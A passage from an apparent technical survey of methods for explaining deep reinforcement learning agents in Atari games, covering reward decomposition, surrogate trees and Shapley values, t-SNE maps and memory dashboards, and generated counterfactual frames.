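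$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c\in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c\in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total, and the display shows the parts of each action's total as a group of bars. Van Seijen and colleagues had used separate value functions to speed up learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed using them as explanations.

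Suppose Ms. Pacman has a cherry to her left, close to a ghost, and a long row of dots to her right. A dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, and the designer has added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Dots | Fruit | Ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 45 | 90 | −60 | 75 |
| Right | 85 | 0 | −12 | 73 |
| Left minus right | −40 | +90 | −48 | +2 |

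The cherry is ten decisions away, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it counts for 90. The −60 corresponds to roughly a 6% chance of touching a ghost. A chart of the totals would show 75 against 73, making the two moves look much alike. The bars show that going left is a gamble on the cherry, while going right is safer and collects more dots.

The bottom row of the table is what Saulières calls a reward difference explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the fruit alone is enough, because 90 is more than 40 + 48. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from a trained agent in Gopher. Compared with moving left and firing, moving left was better by 0.396 in rewards from the gopher and worse by 0.047 in rewards from the ground, so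 the gopher rewards account for the choice.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used bars to show which rewards an agent expects in the Atari version of Ms. Pacman, and these helped people identify the agent's priorities. Their network has shared convolutional layers followed by four heads, one each for normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. They drew the bars only for the chosen action, because some of the nine joystick positions have the same effect in the maze. Viewers therefore cannot compare the expected rewards with those of another move.

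A tall bar can represent many small rewards rather than one large one. One of the agents concentrated on normal pills, which were worth the least, because the maze contains so many of them. The bar also doesn't show whether a reward is one second away or ten.

### Where the bars come from

Designers cannot add these bars to an agent that is already trained, because the network has to learn each part separately, from rewards already sorted by type. The game score is not always enough to sort them. In Ms. Pacman, the first blue ghost and a strawberry are both worth 200 points, so the designer needs some other signal to tell them apart.

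The game also doesn't deduct points when Ms. Pacman loses a life. Van Seijen and colleagues added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost, and Septon and colleagues subtracted ten times the value of a normal pill for dying. Without a penalty, danger would appear only as shorter bars for everything else, since Ms. Pacman collects nothing once she is dead. The display has a ghost bar only because a designer chose to add a penalty, and that choice also changes how the agent plays.

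The extra structure does not seem to reduce performance much. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that decomposes its reward and outperforms Rainbow on Atari games with several sources of reward. Van Seijen and colleagues' agent scored 25,304 points in Ms. Pacman, against 15,693 for a human player. But this agent received object positions instead of raw pixels and relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge about the game.

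A more serious problem is that the bars can be wrong as forecasts. In van Seijen and colleagues' basic method, training moves each part towards the value of its own best next action:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow R_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

Suppose the next state is a junction, with fruit worth 90 to the left, dots worth 85 to the right, and time to collect only one of them. The fruit estimate is calculated as if the agent will go left, and the dots estimate as if it will go right. One step earlier, the estimates are 89 and 84, which add up to 173, although the agent can get at most 89. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this method with one that uses the same next action for every estimate, the action with the highest total. The bars would then show 89 for fruit and 0 for dots.

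Juozapaitis and colleagues knew that earlier algorithms could produce inconsistent parts, but Septon and colleagues still updated each head separately. Each bar in their display therefore shows roughly what the agent could collect if it pursued only that type of reward. They argue that the bars reflect the agent's true policy, which is right in the sense that the agent chooses actions by the sum of the bars. But a viewer who reads the bars as predictions of the coming game will overestimate what the agent will collect.

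The bars also don't show why the network expects a given amount of fruit or danger. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, addressed this by computing saliency maps for each bar. They used their own strategy game instead of an Atari game, and changed the properties of objects as well as removing them, for example turning a friend into an enemy or a big fort into a small one. Combining bars with object saliency would also work in Ms. Pacman. An object's $w$ can be computed for each $Q_c$, and the results add up to its $w$ for the whole Q-value, so the display could link a particular ghost to the ghost bar.

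### Imitating the agent with a simpler model

Showing rewards by type helps little in a game that has only one type. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, point out that every reward in Breakout comes from hitting a brick, so reward bars cannot show anything about the ball or the paddle. They instead built a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to choose the same actions as the agent.

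Their program takes the most common colour on the screen as background and treats each connected patch of any other colour as an object. It records each object's appearance, position and velocity. They had a Rainbow agent play each Atari game 25 times and fitted a decision tree to predict its actions from these features. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the paddle is left of a certain column, and each branch ends in an action.

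The table gives the share of moves on which the tree matched the agent. The last column comes from a separate test of whether the two rely on the same objects.

| Game | Match | Match with sticky actions | Agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 98.0% | 88.7% | 94.6% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
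| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

The 98.0% for Ms. Pacman probably overstates how well the tree matches the agent. Without sticky actions, the recorded games differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move. Van Seijen and colleagues note that Ms. Pacman opens with an inactive period longer than the longest such wait, so the 25 games may have been nearly identical. On five further games with sticky actions, which make a harder test, the match rose to 98.5% in Ms. Pacman but fell to 66.9% in Asterix. This suggests that five games are too few to be conclusive.

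Many moves are also easy to predict. An agent halfway along a corridor usually keeps going, and a tree can match that move without capturing what the agent does at junctions. In Breakout, the top three levels of the tree all concern the paddle, and much of the weight is on whether it is already moving left or right.

For the last column, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the 10% of objects that mattered most to a surrogate, in order to change the surrogate's prediction. When they ran the agent on the altered state, its action changed 72% of the time on average over 13 games. This is some evidence that the surrogate and the agent depend on the same objects. But they did not alter unimportant objects for comparison, and an agent may react to any strange screen. The surrogate in this test was also a group of 100 trees, which is much harder to read than a single tree.

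### Shapley values

To rank the objects, Sieusahai and Guzdial used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the $n$ features that describe the state, which together form the set $N$. Let $v(C)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

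The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the set $C$. The fraction weights each change so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over every order in which the features could be added.

The Shapley calculation helps with the two ghosts that each block the left-hand corridor, which both score zero when hidden one at a time. Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 0.5 without information about either ghost, and 0.9 with information about one or both. Whichever ghost comes first adds 0.4, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.2 of the total 0.4 rise.

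The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Sieusahai and Guzdial used a fast method that computes exact values for decision trees. Someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. One option is to average the output over states the agent visits that share the known features, which avoids impossible screens.

### ReShap

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) take that approach to Shapley values and also fit surrogates to agents in Ms. Pacman and Road Runner. Their features are 16 numbers, $F_1$ to $F_{16}$, that a convolutional network computes from the stacked frames, rather than objects. The surrogates are decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions, fitted to the actions in 1,000 recorded games per agent. The Shapley values describe how much each feature contributes to the agent's decisions and are not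 used to fit the surrogates.

One decision in Ms. Pacman passes through the tree as follows. The agent is an actor-critic agent trained with a method called PPO.

1. The first test is whether $F_{13}$ is at most 0.81. Its value is 6.81, so the path goes right.
2. The next test is whether $F_7$ is at most 1.97. Its value is 0.00, so the path goes left.
3. The last test is whether $F_{11}$ is at most 20.08. Its value is 11.71, so the path goes left again and ends at action 7, which is diagonally down and to the right.

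The same path covers 76,141 recorded states, and the agent chose action 7 in 99.7% of them. Each step is easy to follow, but none refers to ghosts or pellets because the 16 features have no known meaning, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They used a language model to put the path into words, but the resulting text mostly restates the thresholds. The tree also explains only how the 16 numbers lead to an action, not how the network produces those numbers.

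Features chosen by people can name objects, but they depend on how those people define an object. Sieusahai and Guzdial's tree can refer to a paddle or a ball because they defined an object as a patch of one colour. When the ball touches the paddle in Breakout, the two have the same colour and become a single new object. In Boxing, the moving arms produce many different shapes, and the features do not include the position of one boxer relative to the other. The tree's match with the agent fell to 58.0% on Boxing games it had not been fitted to.

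Qian and colleagues also let the surrogates play Ms. Pacman in the agents' place. The table shows the surrogates' reward as a share of the original agent's.

| Surrogate | Copy of the PPO agent | Copy of the DQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | about 100% | about 100% |
| Logistic regression | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Linear regression | 64.3% | 41.9% |

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In Ms. Pacman, action 6 is up-left, action 7 is down-right and action 8 is down-left. For a state halfway between 6 and 8, linear regression predicts 7, which moves Ms. Pacman the wrong way. Logistic regression avoids this by giving each action its own score.

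The trees' success is less impressive because the agents were easy to copy. The PPO agent used only four of the nine actions in the recorded games. A third agent made the same move in all 173,506 recorded states, so Qian and colleagues disregard its results. They also print only the top three levels of the trees to keep them legible, but the scores come from the full trees playing the game.

A model can play as well as the agent without making the same choices. The clearest evidence comes from Qian and colleagues' experiment with Lunar Lander, which is not an Atari game. A decision tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the goal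 is to replace the agent, but a model that lands far better than the agent is probably a poor guide to the agent's mistakes.

A display could run the surrogate and the agent side by side and withhold the explanation whenever they choose different actions. This would catch the obvious failures, but two models can choose the same action for different reasons.

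## How can the network's internal state and memory be displayed?

Other researchers display the activity of the agent's own network instead of fitting a surrogate. The last hidden layer of a typical DQN produces 512 numbers for each decision, and a recurrent agent also has its memory. Like the 16 features in ReShap, these numbers have no labels. A display can arrange them so that patterns stand out, but a person still has to work out what the patterns mean.

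### Maps of game states

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) drew maps on which each point is one moment in a game. They let a trained DQN play and recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer in each of 120,000 states. They reduced these to 50 numbers per state with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) to give each state a position on the map.

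t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. If $x_i$ is the activity in state $i$ and $y_i$ its position on the map, the method turns both kinds of distance into probabilities:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

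t-SNE averages $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$ and scales the results to sum to one, which gives $p_{ij}$. It then moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. It chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state, so that states in crowded and sparse regions have about the same effective number of neighbours.

The resulting cloud of dots is hard to interpret without colour, so Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by estimated value, by time, and by game-specific features they extracted by hand, such as the number of missing bricks in Breakout or the oxygen level in Seaquest. Clicking a point shows the game frame and a gradient saliency map.

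In Breakout, three clusters contain the states where the agent digs a tunnel on the left of the wall. Once the agent enters them, it stays until the tunnel is open, and every path out passes through a single point on the map. The estimated value rises as the tunnel deepens and peaks when it opens. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these states form their own cluster, with values as high as those in the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. That is plausible, but the network calculates its Q-values directly from this layer, so we should expect some grouping by future reward.

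The Seaquest map helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. On the map, the agent's states separate by oxygen level and by whether it has picked up a diver, but having a diver does not raise the estimated value. The agent never visits the lowest third of the screen and never collects more than two divers, although a large bonus requires six. Zahavy and colleagues blame the long delay before that bonus and the clipping of rewards during training, which shrinks the bonus.

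In Pacman, the agent collects the four bonus pellets in the corners in a fixed order and at very specific times. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that its policy depends mainly on location. A memorised route would look similar, since the emulator had no randomness of its own.

The maps also showed a possible fault in the training set-up. At the start of a game there are no earlier frames to stack, so the DQN uses zeros in their place. These opening states appeared in isolated zones of the maps and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead of using zeros.

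### From a map to a diagram

A map of 120,000 points is hard to read as a strategy. Zahavy and colleagues therefore condensed it into a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, a diagram with clusters of states as its nodes and the agent's moves between clusters as its arrows. They described each state by its two map coordinates and its estimated value, then sorted the states into 15 to 25 clusters with a variant of the k-means algorithm. Ordinary k-means puts a state in the cluster with the nearest centre $\mu_i$. The variant also looks at the $w$ states before and after it:

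$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{k=-w}^{w} \lVert x_{t+k}-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

A single odd frame is then less likely to land in a different cluster from its neighbours in time.

Each passage from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ counts as a skill. The recorded games supply its probability $P_{ij}$, its average length in steps $k_{ij}$ and its average discounted reward $R_{ij}$. If 80 of 100 departures from a digging cluster lead to a cluster where the ball bounces above the wall, that arrow has a probability of 0.8. The value of each cluster follows from the values of the clusters the agent goes to next:

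$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\big(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} v_j\big)$$

Zahavy and colleagues built many such models and chose among them by four criteria: agreement with the DQN's values, tight clusters, few exits from a cluster, and predictable transitions. In Breakout, the chosen model recovered most of the structure they had found by hand. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better.

The diagrams have few arrows. For Pacman, Zahavy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agent spends long periods in well-defined regions of the game. However, they had dropped every transition with a probability below 0.1 and favoured models with predictable transitions, which partly explains why there are few arrows.

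They also tested whether the diagram could help detect a bad game early. They built it from 100 games and estimated separate transition probabilities for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then followed 60 new games and stopped any game once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring group. The remaining games had a higher average reward than the full set of 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The diagram therefore gives some warning of low scores, though little in Pacman. The averages rose because the stopped games were left out, not because the agent played better.

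### What a t-SNE map leaves out

The distance between two separate clusters in the picture is a poor guide to how different they are. If two states are far apart in the network, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing to the divergence, wherever their points lie in the picture. The size of a cluster is also unreliable, because $\sigma_i$ adjusts to how crowded each region is.

t-SNE also compares activity that may have no effect on the choice. A DQN computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, $Q(s,a) = w_a\cdot h(s) + b_a$. Breakout has four actions, so only four weighted sums of the 512 numbers matter. Two groups of states can lie far apart on the map and still have the same Q-values. Two neighbouring points can lead to different actions if the best two Q-values are nearly equal. The relevance method of Beylier and colleagues partly avoids this by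 keeping only the hidden units that contribute most to an output.

Colours on the map show what the states in a cluster have in common, which is not necessarily what the network responds to. In Seaquest, the states in some clusters share both a low oxygen level and a flickering oxygen bar. The map does not show whether the network responds to the level, the flicker or something else that occurs with them.

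### Displaying memory

Greydanus and colleagues shrank the entire 256-unit memory of their recurrent agents by 1% and plotted how much this changed the policy at each time step. They could not blur regions of the memory, as they did with the screen for saliency maps, because its units have no position on the screen. In Pong and Breakout, the curve peaked just before the ball met the paddle. The role of memory in Space Invaders was less clear.

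The peak suggests that the agent relies on memory to time its return, but Greydanus and colleagues caution that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1% at the same steps would help test this. If the resulting curve had the same peak, the peak would not be specific to memory. Because the method treats all 256 units as a block, even a clear result would show only when memory matters, not which units matter.

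*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) shows each unit separately. It is designed for ViZDoom, a test bed based on the first-person shooter Doom. The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to remember the rest. In the main task, it must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and it dies if it takes one too early.

DRLViz displays an agent's memory, which holds 128 numbers between −1 and 1, as a heat map with one row per number and one column per step. Negative values are blue and positive ones are orange. A game of 525 steps fills 67,200 cells, and the analyst can sort the rows by, for example, how much they change. Other views show the agent's screen, its action probabilities, its path on a floor plan and a t-SNE map of its memory. Timelines mark events such as an item coming into view. Selecting a stretch of time in one view selects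 it in the others.

Three researchers who build such agents each explored DRLViz for 35 minutes. One of them had designed the agent and worked closely on the tool. Another noticed a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange afterwards, and took it as a record of having seen the green armour. He then looked at a second game, where the row started out grey and no armour was in view, whereas the red armour had been visible from the start of the first game. He concluded that the row recorded armour more generally, and also whether the agent had picked up the green one, so a label based on the first game alone would have been wrong. Jaunet and colleagues treat such readings as hypotheses that need testing outside the tool.

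The researchers ran one test of their own on a simpler ViZDoom task, with an agent that had 512 memory units. When they set the less active half to zero, the agent survived an average of 494 steps instead of 504 over 100 games and collected 37.9 health packs instead of 37.6. Much of the memory was therefore unnecessary for this task. The test does not show that the brightest rows are the important ones, because the researchers did not compare this result with removing a random half.

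*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar tool for Atari, DRLIVE, which summarises long games and ranks memory units by several measures. The analyst can also go beyond matching colours to events by changing one thing in the input and watching how a unit responds, to find out what it has stored. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that studies with several deep learning experts supported the tool's usefulness.

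### Dashboards for developers

Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *DQNViz*, put training, behaviour and internal activity into one dashboard, with Breakout as the main example. Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019) describe the same design and results in a patent application, *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*. The dashboard has four linked views:

- The statistics view charts rewards, actions and other measures over the whole of training, here 200 rounds called epochs.
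- The epoch view breaks down the actions and rewards in one epoch, game by game.
- The trajectory view draws the paddle's position as a curve and marks each action, reward, random move and lost life.
- The segment view shows how strongly each of the network's 160 convolutional filters responded during a selected stretch of play, and to which pixels.

The analyst can also search the record of actions like text, for patterns such as 30 or more steps without a move or repeated switching between left and right.

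The trajectory view showed the agent moving back and forth without scoring until a random move broke the pattern. When the developers removed the random moves, which had made up 5% of the total, a single game lasted for all 25,000 steps of the test. The agent did nothing for about 60% of that time, including a stretch of roughly 15,000 steps in which it never launched a new ball.

The developers then wrote a rule that makes a random move only when the agent keeps repeating itself without reward. Their first version recognised cycles of up to seven steps. The dashboard showed a cycle of about 50 steps, in which the ball repeated the same path, so they raised the limit to 50. The table gives Wang, Gou and colleagues' averages over ten runs of 25,000 steps.

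| Random moves | Number of random moves | Games played | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 |
| 2% of the time | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 |
| Only when the agent repeats itself | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 |

The rule earned 30% more than random moves made at nearly the same rate, so the gain came from the timing of the moves. This is strong evidence that the dashboard helped its developers, although the discovery came from the record of actions and rewards rather than the view of the filters. In the filter view, one filter responded to the tunnel in one stretch of play and to the ball in another, so a label such as "ball detector" may be accurate only for the frames it was based on.

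A 2021 dashboard for DQNs combines a t-SNE map, a view of the parts of the screen that activate the convolutional layers, a timeline of actions, and a chart of the Q-values for every action. Each line in the chart represents one state. In Pong, the lines were nearly flat when the ball was far from the paddle, which means the choice of action hardly mattered. The lines had clear peaks when the paddle had to move to reach the ball.

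### Who can use these displays?

Greydanus and colleagues argue that t-SNE clusters and statistics about states and actions tell people little without a background in machine learning. They did not test this claim, but the DRLViz study suggests that such displays can be demanding even for specialists. All three experts rated the t-SNE map the most useful view, but they found the tool for zooming in on memory rows hard to use. One felt overwhelmed at first, and two had trouble understanding some of the ways to sort the rows.

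The displays also require access to the network's internal activity. Uber's Atari Zoo, an open collection of trained agents and analysis tools, made this easier for outside researchers. Interpreting a cluster still requires knowledge of the game. Zahavy and colleagues found hand-made features very powerful for this, but someone has to write new ones for each game.

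## Can the display show the expected future, or what would change the choice?

A map of internal activity leaves the viewer to work out which details matter for a move. A counterfactual state is more direct because it shows a game frame that is close to the real one but would lead the agent to choose a different action. Other displays indicate what may happen next by showing when the agent expects rewards or how play continued after a similar past moment. Saulières found only five works that explain agents with counterfactual states.

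Changing pixels one by one until the agent chooses a different action does not work well. When Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing method of this kind on Atari frames in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, the results were either identical to the original frames or covered in specks. The team therefore trained a network to learn what game frames look like and draw new ones.

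### Changing an encoded frame

Olson and colleagues start from a finished actor-critic agent. Its layers turn the last four frames into 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$, and its final layer turns these into action probabilities, $\pi(z)$. Around this frozen agent they train several networks:

- The encoder $E$ compresses the current frame into 16 numbers.
- The generator $G$ redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
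- The discriminator $D$ tries to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder compresses $z$ into 128 numbers with one network, $E_W$, and restores it with another, $D_W$.

Each part adds a term to the training loss, averaged over the recorded frames:

$$L_{AE} = \lVert G(E(s),\pi(z)) - s\rVert^2, \qquad L_D = \lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(z)\rVert^2$$

$$L_{Adv} = -\lambda\, H(D(E(s))), \qquad L_{WAE} = \lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z\rVert^2 + \mathrm{MMD}$$

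The first term is low when the generator redraws the frame accurately. Alone, it would let the generator ignore the action probabilities, because the encoder could pass on everything needed. The discriminator and the third term prevent this. The entropy $H$ is highest when the discriminator's prediction is spread evenly over all actions, so the encoder learns to leave out information that reveals the action. The generator then has to get that information from the action probabilities. In the last term, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) keeps the compressed codes close to a smooth distribution. Without it, a small change to a code could land in a gap between codes and produce an unrealistic frame.

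To make a counterfactual state for a new action $a'$:

1. The program computes $E(s)$ and the compressed code $E_W(A(s))$ for the current frame.
2. It moves the compressed code by gradient descent, making $a'$ more likely while staying near the starting point:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\Big\{\lVert z_w - E_W(A(s))\rVert^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_W(z_w),a')\big)\Big\}$$

3. It restores the new code to 256 numbers, and the agent's final layer turns these into new action probabilities.
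4. The generator draws a frame from the new probabilities and the unchanged $E(s)$.

Setting the probability of $a'$ to 1 would be simpler, but agents rarely output such a distribution and the generator would produce poor frames from it.

The second part of the formula keeps falling after $a'$ has become the agent's preferred action, so the result is not necessarily the smallest change that flips the action. The size of the change also depends on $\lambda$. Olson and colleagues found that low values made the changes almost invisible and high values distorted the frames. They used 50 for most agents and 100 for one whose counterfactuals would otherwise have been hard to see. A large change in the picture therefore does not show that the agent firmly preferred its original action.

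### Translating a frame from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler, Olson and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as image translation. Image translation programs can turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra without changing the field behind it. In this method, each action $a_i$ defines a category of images, $A_i = \{s : \pi(s) = a_i\}$, which contains every frame in which the agent chooses that action. Turning a "left" frame into a "right" frame should change only what matters to the choice.

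They use StarGAN, an existing generative adversarial network. Such a network has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. In StarGAN the discriminator also learns to name the category, here the agent's action. Besides a term for realism, the generator's loss has two terms:

$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big], \qquad L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\big]$$

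The first loss is low when the discriminator assigns the new frame to the requested action $a'$. For the second, the generator translates the frame to $a'$ and back to the original action $a$, and the loss is low when this restores the original frame. The second loss limits changes only indirectly, since a large change doesn't raise it if the generator can undo the change.

In this training, a discriminator trained on frames labelled with the agent's actions replaces the agent. Huber and colleagues recorded 400,000 frames per agent, making a fifth of the moves random for variety, then left out the frames with random moves. For Pacman they also removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action, which left between 40,580 and 277,045 frames. The generator then trained for 200,000 rounds of 16 frames. Without the data cleaning, the success rate for one Pacman agent fell from 59%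 to 45%.

The table compares the two methods. Each cell gives Olson and colleagues' method first and GANterfactual-RL second.

| Agent | Agent takes the requested action | Proximity | Pixel values left unchanged | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal rewards | 28% / 59% | 0.992 / 0.997 | 33% / 73% | 0.085 / 0.011 |
| Pacman, rewards for power pills only | 20% / 49% | 0.993 / 0.997 | 32% / 70% | 0.566 / 0.011 |
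| Pacman, rewards for survival | 20% / 46% | 0.992 / 0.995 | 32% / 45% | 0.020 / 0.013 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% / 70% | 0.995 / 0.998 | 89% / 97% | 6.180 / 0.011 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own cannon | 17% / 53% | 0.995 / 0.998 | 94% / 96% | 0.020 / 0.011 |

The first column of results, which Huber and colleagues call validity, matters most, because a frame that does not produce the requested action is not a counterfactual. The Pacman agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so about 20% and 17% of requests would succeed by chance if they were spread evenly over the actions. The older method does little better, probably because its loss does not measure which action the finished frame produces. Proximity is 1 minus the average change in pixel values, as a share of the full range. It is not very informative here, because most of the screen is background and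 both methods score above 0.99.

GANterfactual-RL still fails in 30% to 54% of cases. A display could run the agent on each generated frame and discard the failures, but many moves would then have no explanation. The generator takes 0.011 seconds a frame, which is fast enough to keep up with fifteen decisions a second.

### What a counterfactual adds to a heat map

Huber and colleagues give an example from Pacman in which the agent does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner while a ghost is on the screen. A heat map might mark both the pill and the ghost, but that would not show whether the agent is avoiding the ghost or has not learned the shortest route. In the counterfactual frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the direct path, which supports the explanation that it was avoiding the ghost.

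Object saliency could settle the same question by erasing the ghost, if the experimenter checks the action as well as the Q-value. But a generated frame can also add, move or recolour objects, not just remove them. In a Seaquest example from Olson and colleagues, the submarine would turn around and fire if a new enemy appeared on the left. In Q\*bert, where the player hops onto cubes to change their colour, the agent would hop up and to the left if the cube up and to the right already had its new colour.

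A single counterfactual shows one change that would have been enough to change the agent's action, but there may be others. In the earlier three-action example, hiding the pellet and hiding the ghost each made the agent turn left, but a display with one altered frame would show only one of them. If the altered frame differs from the original in several places, the viewer also cannot tell which difference changed the action. To find out, one could undo the changes one at a time and rerun the agent after each.

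### Artefacts and impossible frames

Small objects are the hardest to preserve in generated frames, because a misplaced bullet affects only a few pixels and adds little to the training loss. Olson and colleagues ignored errors in nearly correct pixels during training so that the many easy background pixels would not dominate the loss, but shots in Space Invaders still disappeared occasionally. A viewer may mistake such an error for evidence that the agent was responding to the missing shot.

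The highlights that Olson and colleagues show beside each pair of frames have the same problem. They mark every difference between the original frame and the generated counterfactual, including the generator's drawing errors. Comparing the counterfactual with the generator's redrawing of the original frame would keep many of these errors out of the highlights.

Some counterfactual frames could never occur in the game. One from Seaquest has two submarines, although no frame in the training data does. The generator apparently drew one for each likely position. Saulières shows a Ms. Pacman frame that is supposed to make the agent go left instead of right, but Ms. Pacman is missing from it. The agent's response to such a frame is weak evidence of how it plays.

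Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the model 1.93. The researchers call this quality fidelity, but it refers to how closely the frames resemble the game, not the agent's network. The difference between real frames and counterfactual states was not statistically significant, but with 30 raters this is weak evidence that people cannot tell them apart.

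Motion is also a problem, because both methods generate one frame while the agents need four. To test a frame, Huber and colleagues copied it four times, so every object stands still. The agent may then change its action because the motion is gone, rather than because of anything in the picture. Testing the original frame the same way would show how often this happens.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, make this criticism and generate all four frames. They also give the generator a saliency map $m$ and penalise changes outside the bright areas:

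$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert (s-s')\odot(1-m)\rVert_1\big]$$

Their loss uses the real agent's response to the new frames instead of a stand-in. They report better validity and smaller changes than both earlier methods in tests that include Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. However, the empty water in the Seaquest example would probably be dark on the saliency map, so the penalty would discourage the generator from drawing an enemy there. Any error in the map also carries over to the counterfactual.

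*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for these agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Samadi and colleagues also used a simulated highway and roundabout, which are a modest step beyond those environments.

### Rewards by time step

A Q-value is a total of expected rewards, so it does not show when they should arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, or up to a chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. These values are similar even though the coins give a steady series of rewards and the chest gives a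 single late one.

Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list. The first $N$ entries are the discounted rewards expected at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last entry covers everything after that:

$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}r_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

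All the expectations assume that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the rewards depend on one another:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big] = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[\gamma^i r_{t+i}] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]$$

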